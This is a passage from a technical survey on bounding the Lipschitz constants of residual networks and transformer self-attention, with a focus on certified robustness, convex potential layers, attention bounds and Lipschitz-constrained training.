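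The largest network that Meunier and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 135 of these blocks. The triangle inequality would bound its Lipschitz constant by about 10^64, while the eigenvalue argument bounds it by 1. The network classified 78.5% of the test images correctly and certified 64.4% at a radius of 0.14 and 33.0% at 0.42. SOC, a design with orthogonal convolutions, did slightly worse with 20 layers, reaching 78.0%, 62.7% and 30.3%. On CIFAR-100, SOC was slightly better.

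A bound of 1 can still be loose, because convex potential blocks may shrink changes that orthogonal layers preserve. Meunier and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why their networks did much better under attack than their certificates would indicate. At a perturbation size of 0.8 on CIFAR-10, their smallest network was more than 10% more accurate under attack than SOC with ten layers. But the attack used only ten steps, and a stronger one might narrow the gap.

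The proof also needs the correct value of ‖θ‖. Meunier and colleagues compute it by power iteration, which approaches the norm from below. If the estimate is 2% too small, the step is 4% too long, and the block's Lipschitz constant can reach 1.08.

SLL layers, a later design that Brau and colleagues list next to CPL, avoid computing this norm. They give each hidden unit its own step length:

$$z=x-2\,\theta^{\top}T^{-1}\sigma(\theta x+b),\qquad T_r=\sum_m|\theta_r\cdot\theta_m|$$

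Here $\theta_r$ is the weight row of unit r, and T is the diagonal matrix with entries $T_r$. The eigenvalue argument still holds if $T-\theta\theta^{\top}$ has no negative eigenvalue. This choice of T guarantees this, because each diagonal entry of this matrix equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Setting every $T_r$ to ‖θ‖² recovers the convex potential layer.

Neither the convex potential layer nor SLL always allows longer steps than the other. For the three-unit network with weight rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), the convex potential layer multiplies each unit's contribution by 2/3, while SLL multiplies the first two by 1 and the third by 1/2.

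### Residual blocks trained in the ordinary way

In an ordinary ResNet, the branch has separate matrices before and after its activation. If it computes Gσ(Wx + b), the Jacobian of the block is I + GDW, where D is the diagonal matrix of the activation's derivatives. Ordinary training does not force G to be a negative multiple of the transpose of W, so GDW need not be symmetric, and the branch may add to a change in the input as well as counteract it. The bound of 1 depends on the block's special construction, so we cannot apply it to an ordinary ResNet that has already been trained.

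A closed-form bound can still use the relation between G and W. Splitting each slope into 1/2 and a remainder between −1/2 and 1/2, as in the Combettes–Pesquet bound, gives

$$\|I+GDW\|_2\;\le\;\|I+\tfrac12GW\|_2+\tfrac12\|G\|_2\|W\|_2$$

This bound is never larger than $1+\|G\|_2\|W\|_2$, because its first term accounts for part of the cancellation between the branch and the skip connection. For a convex potential block, it is at most 2 instead of 3, so the bound for ten blocks is at most 1,024 instead of 59,049.

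Semidefinite programs like LipSDP keep more. In the block x − 2·max(0, x), suppose the input changes by δ and the hidden unit's output by s. The output of the block changes by δ − 2s, and

$$\delta^2-(\delta-2s)^2=4s(\delta-s)\;\ge\;0$$

LipSDP uses the inequality s(δ − s) ≥ 0 for each hidden unit, so it proves the exact constant of 1. The table compares the bounds over all inputs for this block and for the same block with a plus sign.

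| Bound | x − 2·max(0, x) | x + 2·max(0, x) |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle inequality | 3 | 3 |
| Pairs of paths | 2.24 | 3 |
| Split slopes | 1 | 3 |
| Semidefinite program | 1 | 3 |
| True constant | 1 | 3 |

Two papers from 2024 extend semidefinite bounds to whole residual networks. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* gives a single matrix condition for a stack of residual blocks whose activations sort their inputs. The condition contains products such as $W_2G_1$, which describe how one branch acts on an earlier branch's output, so it can account for cancellation between blocks.

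*Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) uses a smaller condition for each layer or block. Between layers, it passes a matrix that defines a weighted distance, instead of a single number. This preserves some information about which directions the later layers amplify. The method also covers convolutions and pooling.

The first of these papers also shows that the bound depends on how a network is written. Its test networks use MaxMin, which sorts pre-activations in pairs. MaxMin can be written as a residual ReLU block, because max(x, y) = x + max(0, y − x). For an MNIST network with eight weight matrices and 32 units per layer, the usual slope inequalities applied to a residual form gave a bound of 1,079. The plain product of norms, which takes the Lipschitz constant of each sorting step to be 1, gave 780. New inequalities designed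 for sorting gave 401, and the largest sampled gradient was 113.

Writing each sorting step as a convex potential block and applying the triangle inequality would multiply the 780 by 3^7, to about 1.7 million. The semidefinite program recovered most of that loss but not all of it. The rest probably comes from the choice of residual form, because the slope inequalities are enough to prove a constant of 1 for the convex potential form.

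### Batch normalization inside the branch

The branches of most image ResNets also contain batch normalization. During training, this operation subtracts each channel's mean over a batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The output for one image therefore depends on the other images in the batch. After training, the network normally uses stored means and standard deviations, so the operation becomes a fixed linear map plus a constant. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of learned scale to standard deviation in any channel.

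This ratio can be large for channels that vary little, so bounding the normalization separately from the convolution before it can make the bound looser than necessary. The same can happen with any two layers that undo each other's uneven stretching. If the two layers have a combined norm of 1 but the product of their norms is 10, and the rest of the branch has constant 1, the block's bound is 11 instead of 2. Merging the stored scales into the convolution before computing its norm avoids this problem.

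Designs with a built-in bound can do without normalization. Meunier and colleagues trained convex potential networks with up to 1,000 layers without it.

### The ResNet experiment of 2017

Hein and Andriushchenko tested their cross-Lipschitz penalty on a ResNet with 32 weight layers, trained on CIFAR-10. With the penalty, their attack needed perturbations 2 to 3 times as large as with weight decay or dropout, with and without data augmentation. Test error was slightly higher, and computing the gradients for the penalty made training ten times slower.

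Their formula gives no guarantee for a network this deep. The triangle inequality would have given one, but it would probably have been too loose to be useful. A ResNet of this type has 15 blocks, so even with a branch constant of 1 in every block, the bound for the blocks alone would be 2^15 = 32,768.

Without a guarantee, the improvement is hard to interpret. The attack uses the gradients at the image to choose its direction, and the penalty shrinks the differences between those gradients at the training images. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the attack being less effective, not from the decision boundary being farther away. Hein and Andriushchenko called tight guarantees for deep networks a major open problem.

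### What residual networks with a constant of 1 can compute

Forcing every block to have a constant of at most 1 can rule out useful functions, as it does for plain ReLU networks. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks with norm-constrained weights cannot represent the absolute value while preserving the length of the gradient. A single convex potential block can do this, apart from the sign, because x − 2·max(0, x) = −|x|.

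In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) proved the much more general result that, on any closed and bounded set of inputs, residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can approximate any single-output function with such a constant as closely as desired. The networks use blocks of the convex potential form. One block can replace two numbers with their maximum and minimum, so a stack of blocks can compute maxima of minima of linear functions. Stacks can therefore represent every 1-Lipschitz function made of finitely many linear pieces, and these functions can approximate all other 1-Lipschitz functions.

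Such networks can therefore approximate the signed distance to a two-class decision boundary arbitrarily well, and the certified radius is exact for that function.

But the theorem leaves the first weight matrix unconstrained and only requires the whole network to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In the construction, the first matrix can have one row for each linear piece. With 100 nearly identical rows of length 1, its norm and the product bound are both close to 10, although the true constant is 1. The usual designs limit the norm of the first matrix to 1, and Murari and colleagues state that their theory does not show whether those networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues cite the theorem as evidence that the residual term is sufficient in CPL and SLL networks, which is more than the theorem proves.

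The network in a second theorem replaces the unconstrained matrix with linear maps between the blocks and needs a width of only d + 3 for d inputs. These maps can have a norm above 1, but their constraints keep each of the first three coordinates, and the remaining ones taken together, 1-Lipschitz in the input. The output is a weighted combination of the coordinates, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, so it is 1-Lipschitz too, even though multiplying the layer norms can give a bound above 1.

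Both theorems concern networks with a single output. For several outputs, Murari and colleagues prove that residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, but the approximating networks may have a Lipschitz constant above 1. It therefore remains open whether a classifier with many classes can approximate every such function while keeping a built-in bound of 1 on its full vector of scores.

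## Self-attention: no finite global constant, and what holds on bounded inputs

Skip connections can make a bound loose, but residual networks of standard layers still have a finite Lipschitz constant. Networks with self-attention may not. The input to a self-attention layer is a sequence of N tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$, vectors that each represent a piece of text or a patch of an image. For each token i, the layer computes a weighted average of all tokens and multiplies it by a learned matrix V:

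$$f_i(X)=V\sum_{j=1}^{N}P_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot Ax_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{x_i\cdot Ax_k}}$$

The number $x_i\cdot Ax_j$ is token i's score for token j. The matrix A combines a fixed scaling factor with two learned matrices, one that turns one token into a "query" and one that turns the other into a "key". The exponentials and the division make up the softmax function, which turns the N scores into positive weights that add up to 1. This version is called dot-product attention. Transformers run several such computations, called heads, side by side and combine their outputs.

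### Weights that change with the tokens

Each weight $P_{ij}$ lies between 0 and 1, like the slope of a hidden unit. If the weights were fixed, the layer would be linear, with a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most √N · ‖V‖. But the weights depend on the tokens, so when the tokens change, both factors in the product $P_{ij}x_j$ can change. The change in $P_{ij}$ contributes a term proportional to the norm of $x_j$, which has no upper limit.

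ReLU networks do not have this problem. A ReLU unit's output is also a slope times a pre-activation, but the slope changes only where the pre-activation is zero, so the change in slope adds nothing to the output.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no finite constant in any p-norm with p ≥ 1. One-dimensional tokens are enough to see why. Let V = 1 and let A be a single number a. Differentiating the output for token i with respect to that token gives

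$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=P_{ii}+a\,\mathrm{Var}_i(x)+a\,x_iP_{ii}\,(x_i-f_i)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_i(x)$ is the variance of the tokens, weighted by $P_{i1},\dots,P_{iN}$. If $x_i=0$, all of token i's scores are zero, so all its weights are 1/N. The last term disappears, and the derivative is 1/N + a·Var(x), with the ordinary variance. Spreading the other tokens further apart makes it as large as we like.

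For the tokens 0, t and −t with a = 1, the variance is 2t²/3. The derivative for the first token is 67 at t = 10 and 6,667 at t = 100. When t = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to 57.5. This step raises its score for the token at 100 from 0 to 1 and lowers its score for the token at −100 from 0 to −1, which shifts the average toward 100.

The steep region is narrow because the output always stays within the range of the tokens. With t = 100, moving the first token to 0.1 reduces the derivative to about 0.5. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) proved a general version of this. If all tokens are scaled up together, the local constant eventually settles at √N · ‖V‖ or less, unless some token has a tie for its highest score. A random sequence almost never contains an exact tie, so estimates from sampled gradients could easily miss the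 steepest points.

Kim and colleagues' proof extends to longer token vectors and several heads, and they show that adding constants to the queries and keys does not make the global Lipschitz constant finite.

### Softmax is not the cause

Softmax itself has a finite global Lipschitz constant. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that this constant is exactly 1/2 in every p-norm with p ≥ 1. Most earlier papers had assumed 1, and one had reported 1/4. For example, when there are only two scores and they are equal, raising one by a small amount δ and lowering the other by δ changes each weight by about δ/2.

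Brau and colleagues attribute this to the scores, which multiply one token by another. In the example, moving the first token changes its scores at rate t, which gives one factor of t in the derivative. The other comes from multiplying the changed weights by tokens of size t. Limiting the scores alone would therefore not be enough. If each token's score were its first coordinate and the tokens were (0, t) and (0, −t), raising the first coordinate of the first token by a small δ would still move the average by about δt/2.

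### Are real inputs bounded?

One could object that a transformer never receives arbitrarily long token vectors. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that restricting attention to a bounded set is no significant limitation in practice, because the input space is finite. A language model has a fixed vocabulary with one vector per entry, and pixel values have a fixed range. Most transformers also normalize the token vectors before each attention layer, which limits their length there.

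The objection is correct about the existence of a finite constant on bounded inputs. Dot-product attention has continuous derivatives, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant on every closed and bounded set. Hein and Andriushchenko's Theorem 2.1 requires only a local constant of this kind.

But the constant then depends on how large the token vectors can be. How much this matters depends on what the constant is used for. Meyer and colleagues use it to bound how many examples a prompt can teach a transformer. In their theorem for prompts of a given length, the bound depends on the constant only through its logarithm, so an overestimate by a factor of 10^40 adds only about 92 to the natural logarithm. A certified radius, however, is the margin divided by the constant, so the same overestimate would make the radius 10^40 times too small.

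Distance-based certificates are also harder to use for text. An attacker can only replace one token with another from a finite vocabulary, so a certificate covers no replacements unless its radius is at least the distance from the original token's embedding to the nearest other embedding.

### Bounds for one attention layer

Suppose every token has length at most B. Castin and colleagues proved that the Euclidean constant of one attention head is then at most

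$$\sqrt3\,\|V\|_2\,\sqrt{\|A\|_2^2\,B^4(4N+1)+N}$$

For long tokens, the bound grows with the square of their length and the square root of their number. It also holds for masked attention, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, with N + 1 in place of 4N + 1.

The factor √N is unavoidable. If all tokens put nearly all their weight on the same token, moving that token by δ moves each of the N outputs by about δ, and so moves the output sequence by about √N · δ. When V is the identity matrix, Castin and colleagues proved a lower bound of √(N − 1)/2 that holds up to a sequence length that grows exponentially with B². They checked that for BERT and GPT-2 this limit is far above any length used in practice.

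The two bounds depend on sequence length in the same way, but they differ in how they depend on token norm. In the two language models, the factor multiplying 2 in the exponent of the length limit is on the order of 100 to 1,000, and ‖A‖B² is at least as large. The upper bound is therefore at least several hundred times the lower bound.

Castin and colleagues also state a bound that does not depend on N at all:

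$$\|V\|_2\,(1+3\|A\|_2B^2)\,e^{2\|A\|_2B^2}$$

With ‖V‖ = 1 and ‖A‖B² = 100, it is about 10^89, so it is only useful for sequences of astronomical length.

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, improved the first bound to

$$\|V\|_2\,\sqrt N\,\big(1+2\|A\|_2B^2\big)$$

For long sequences, this is lower by a factor of between about 1.2 and 1.7. Their main result is a bound on the Jacobian at a given input that uses the attention weights at that input:

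$$\|V\|_2\Big(\|P\|_2+2\,\|X\|_2^2\,\|A\|_2\,\max_i m_i\Big)$$

Here X is the matrix whose rows are the tokens, P is the matrix of attention weights, and $m_i$ is the spectral norm of softmax's Jacobian for token i. If p and q are the largest and second-largest weights in row i of P, then $m_i$ is at most p(1 − p + q). This bound is close to zero when one token receives nearly all the weight, equals 1/N when all N tokens receive the same weight, and reaches its maximum of 1/2 when two tokens each receive half the weight. On ViT-L, a large image transformer, the bound was 3.5% higher than $m_i$ on average, while the simpler bound 2p(1 − p) was 85% higher.

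The table compares these bounds on the tokens 0, 10 and −10 with a = 1 and V = 1. It includes an older bound from Specformer, a 2024 training method. Yudin and colleagues criticize this bound because it grows with N².

| Bound | Holds for | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Specformer | These three tokens | 4,800 |
| Castin and colleagues | Any three tokens of length up to 10 | 625 |
| Yudin and colleagues, without attention weights | Any three tokens of length up to 10 | 348 |
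| Yudin and colleagues, with attention weights | These three tokens | 134 |
| Norm of the Jacobian | These three tokens | 67 |

Yudin and colleagues also compared their bound with earlier ones on 5,000 ImageNet images, each divided into 196 patches. Their bound was considerably tighter in every head and layer of ViT-L, even though it can grow in proportion to N while the bound of Castin and colleagues grows only with √N. At this length, the attention weights offset its worse growth rate.

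These measurements apply at the images themselves. A certificate needs a bound for every point of a ball, where the attention weights can change. The simplest safe choice is to replace each unknown quantity with its largest possible value, which is √N for ‖P‖ and 1/2 for $m_i$. On a ball of radius r around X, the constant is then at most

$$\|V\|_2\Big(\sqrt N+\|A\|_2\,(\|X\|_2+r)^2\Big)$$

So one attention head has a closed-form local bound that uses both the weights and the input. For the three tokens and r = 1, the bound is 231. Unlike the formula for one hidden layer, it does not approach the exact value as the ball shrinks. At r = 0 it is still 202, three times the norm of the Jacobian.

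On real text, the local constant grows more slowly than in the worst case. Castin and colleagues measured it in BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. It grew roughly with the fourth root of the passage length, so a passage 16 times as long had about twice the constant. On sequences they constructed to make the constant large, it grew with the square root of the length. In the trained GPT-2 it could grow even faster, apparently because the token vectors in longer passages also had larger norms after normalization.

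### Layer normalization and depth

Layer normalization provides the limit B in these bounds, but it has no finite global Lipschitz constant either. It subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The output has limited length, but when a token's coordinates are nearly equal, dividing by their tiny standard deviation magnifies changes in them. For example, the division turns (0.01, −0.01) into (1, −1) and (−0.01, 0.01) into (−1, 1), making the distance between them 100 times as large. This factor grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero.

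RMSNorm, a simpler version of LayerNorm, divides each token by its length, up to a constant factor. Castin and colleagues point out that RMSNorm followed by attention is equivalent to projecting each token onto the unit sphere and then applying attention with modified weights. The bound they suggest for the combination, their own with B = 1, covers only the attention step. The projection magnifies small changes to a token x by up to 1/‖x‖, so a bound on the combination also needs a lower limit on the length of x.

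Software normally avoids division by zero by adding a small constant to the variance. With a typical value of 0.00001, layer normalization has a Lipschitz constant of about 316 times the largest learned scale. This is finite, but a 12-layer transformer normally applies layer normalization at least 24 times. If the learned scales are 1 and everything between the normalizations has a constant of at least 1, the product of the constants is at least 10^60.

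The attention bounds also multiply across layers. With 100 tokens, one head per layer, ‖V‖ = 1 and ‖A‖B² = 100, the improved bound gives 2,010 for one layer. This value of ‖A‖B² is at the lower end of what Castin and colleagues found in language models. A skip connection around each attention layer adds 1 to the layer's bound, so 12 layers give 2,011^12, or more than 10^39. Several heads per layer make the bound even larger, because the usual bound adds up their constants.

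A closed-form bound for one attention layer therefore does not give a useful bound for a transformer. A layer is most sensitive when widely separated tokens nearly tie, and multiplying the layer bounds assumes that every layer is at such a point, that every normalization receives a nearly constant token, and that the steepest directions of all layers line up. Local bounds could rule out some of these cases, but they would have to track the range of every token through the network, and these ranges widen quickly when a single layer can magnify a perturbation hundreds of times.

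### Replacing the attention formula

Most repairs change the layer so that a better bound holds for all inputs. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance:

$$P_{ij}\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|W^{\top}x_i-W^{\top}x_j\|_2^2}{\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

Here k is the number of coordinates in each query and key. The same matrix W produces the queries and the keys, so each token is at distance zero from itself and its score with itself is the highest possible. A token far away in this distance therefore gets an exponentially small weight, which more than offsets that token's size in the average. For the tokens 0, t and −t with W and k equal to 1, the derivative for the first token does not exceed 1.65 for any t. Kim and colleagues proved that with different matrices for queries and keys, the layer can again lack a finite Lipschitz constant.

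They call this L2 attention. The bound depends on the sequence length N because many distant tokens can still have considerable combined weight. It grows in proportion to log N for p = ∞ and √N · log N for p = 2. For a single head with 196 tokens, k = 64 and weight matrices of norm 1, the Euclidean bound is about 24, however large the token vectors are. The queries and keys share a matrix, which leaves less freedom in choosing the weights. To obtain the bound, Kim and colleagues also multiply each head's output by a matrix built from W.

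LipsFormer, a 2023 design by Qi and colleagues for image transformers, changes more of the network. Luo and colleagues list four changes: CenterNorm replaces layer normalization, scaled cosine similarity replaces the dot product, the skip connections are weighted, and the initial weight matrices have controlled spectral norms. Cosine similarity divides the queries and keys by their norms, so tokens with large norms cannot produce large scores.

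Dividing by a length causes the same problem near zero as layer normalization does, so the bound requires a small positive constant ε in the denominator. Nair's improved value of 1/2 for softmax halves the attention bound, but the bound still grows with N²/√ε. With N = 196 tokens, ε = 0.01 and all other factors equal to 1, it is about 390,000.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) raise two further objections to LipsFormer. LipsFormer does not limit the weight matrices during training, so a bound that starts small may grow. Its official code also sets ε to 0 when normalizing queries and keys, which may leave the network without a finite bound.

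### Attention as a gradient step

A more recent design uses the idea behind the convex potential layer, which subtracts the gradient of a convex function from its input. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, noticed that attention can take this form too. For a query x and a context of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_N$, their layer computes

$$x-\eta\sum_{j=1}^{N}P_j\,Ay_j,\qquad P_j\propto e^{x\cdot Ay_j}$$

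The sum is the gradient, with respect to x, of a convex function, the logarithm of the average of $e^{x\cdot Ay_j}$. The second derivative of this function is the weighted covariance of the vectors $Ay_j$. The same kind of variance made the derivative of ordinary attention unbounded, but here the layer's derivative subtracts it, multiplied by the step size η, from the identity. If M is the maximum possible length of any $Ay_j$ and η is at most 2/M², the layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 with respect to the query.

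When A = 1, the query is 0, and the context is 0, t and −t, the largest permitted step is 2/t². With that step, the derivative is 1 − (2/t²)(2t²/3) = −1/3 for every t.

The step size keeps the layer stable by limiting how far it can move a query. This distance is at most ηM, which is no more than 2/M. If the vectors $Ay_j$ can be as long as 100, one layer can move a token by at most 0.02. The permitted step size also depends on the range of the inputs, so each layer needs its own step-size limit, based on what the earlier layers can produce.

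The constant of 1 holds only while the context stays fixed. An attacker who alters an image usually changes many patches at once, and each patch is part of the others' context. Furuya and colleagues prove that the constant with respect to the context is finite, but it depends on the range of the inputs and the number of layers. A certificate for a whole image would need an explicit value for this constant.

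Their main theorem shows that, on any closed and bounded set of inputs, such transformers can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the query and at most C in the context. The result does not depend on the number of tokens. Like the earlier theorem by Murari and colleagues for residual networks, it has the weakness that it does not limit the norms of the first and last linear maps. It considers only networks whose overall function meets the two limits, so it does not show that networks whose computed bound is 1 can approximate all these functions.

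### Training with an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers on text while limiting the norm of every weight matrix throughout training. They also modified attention and the skip connections, and removed layer normalization. One of their methods, the spectral soft cap, applies a polynomial to each weight matrix after every update, which shrinks the largest singular values and leaves small ones almost unchanged. They could prove that the weight norms never exceed the chosen limit when the optimizer is Muon, because Muon's updates have a known maximum spectral norm.

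A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% validation accuracy on Shakespeare's text. The trade-off between accuracy and a small bound was much harsher for a 145-million-parameter model trained on internet text. With a bound below 10, it reached 21.2%, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the bound rise to 10^264.

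The bound is 10^264 mostly because it is loose. It was computed by adding and multiplying the bounds of the components, which assumes that every component is at its worst at the same time. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the constrained model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. The constrained model also trained stably without the usual safeguards. Limiting the weights therefore clearly helped in practice, even though the bound could not certify anything.

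Yudin and colleagues instead penalize the softmax term in their bound during training. The penalty, called JaSMin, pushes attention toward either spreading evenly or concentrating on one token. For an image transformer on CIFAR-100, the strictest form of JaSMin raised accuracy from 2.1% to 3.6% under AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks, with changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. Ordinary accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. They report that JaSMin also considerably reduced the norm of the whole model's Jacobian at the test images, but this guarantees nothing about nearby points.

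For the network trained without the penalty, 2.1% is also the largest share of test images that any valid bound could have certified as correctly classified at this radius.

### Certified radii so far

Brau and colleagues wrote in their tutorial that, to their knowledge, nobody had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification, and the results of Newhouse and colleagues fit that judgment.

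Furuya and colleagues cite several papers on certified image transformers, so certificates do exist, and the gap is in the size of their radii. One of these papers covers LipShiFT, a 2025 model that, according to Yudin and colleagues, drops attention entirely and shifts parts of the image representation instead. Hu and colleagues made the same choice for LipNeXt. They first considered transformers as the natural way to build a larger certified model, but rejected attention because it "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control".

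Randomized smoothing can certify a transformer without a Lipschitz bound on it. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the unchanged network on each and returns the most common prediction. The clearer the majority, the larger the radius within which the prediction is guaranteed not to change. Brau and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and that each prediction requires many runs of the network, whereas a network with a known Lipschitz constant needs one.
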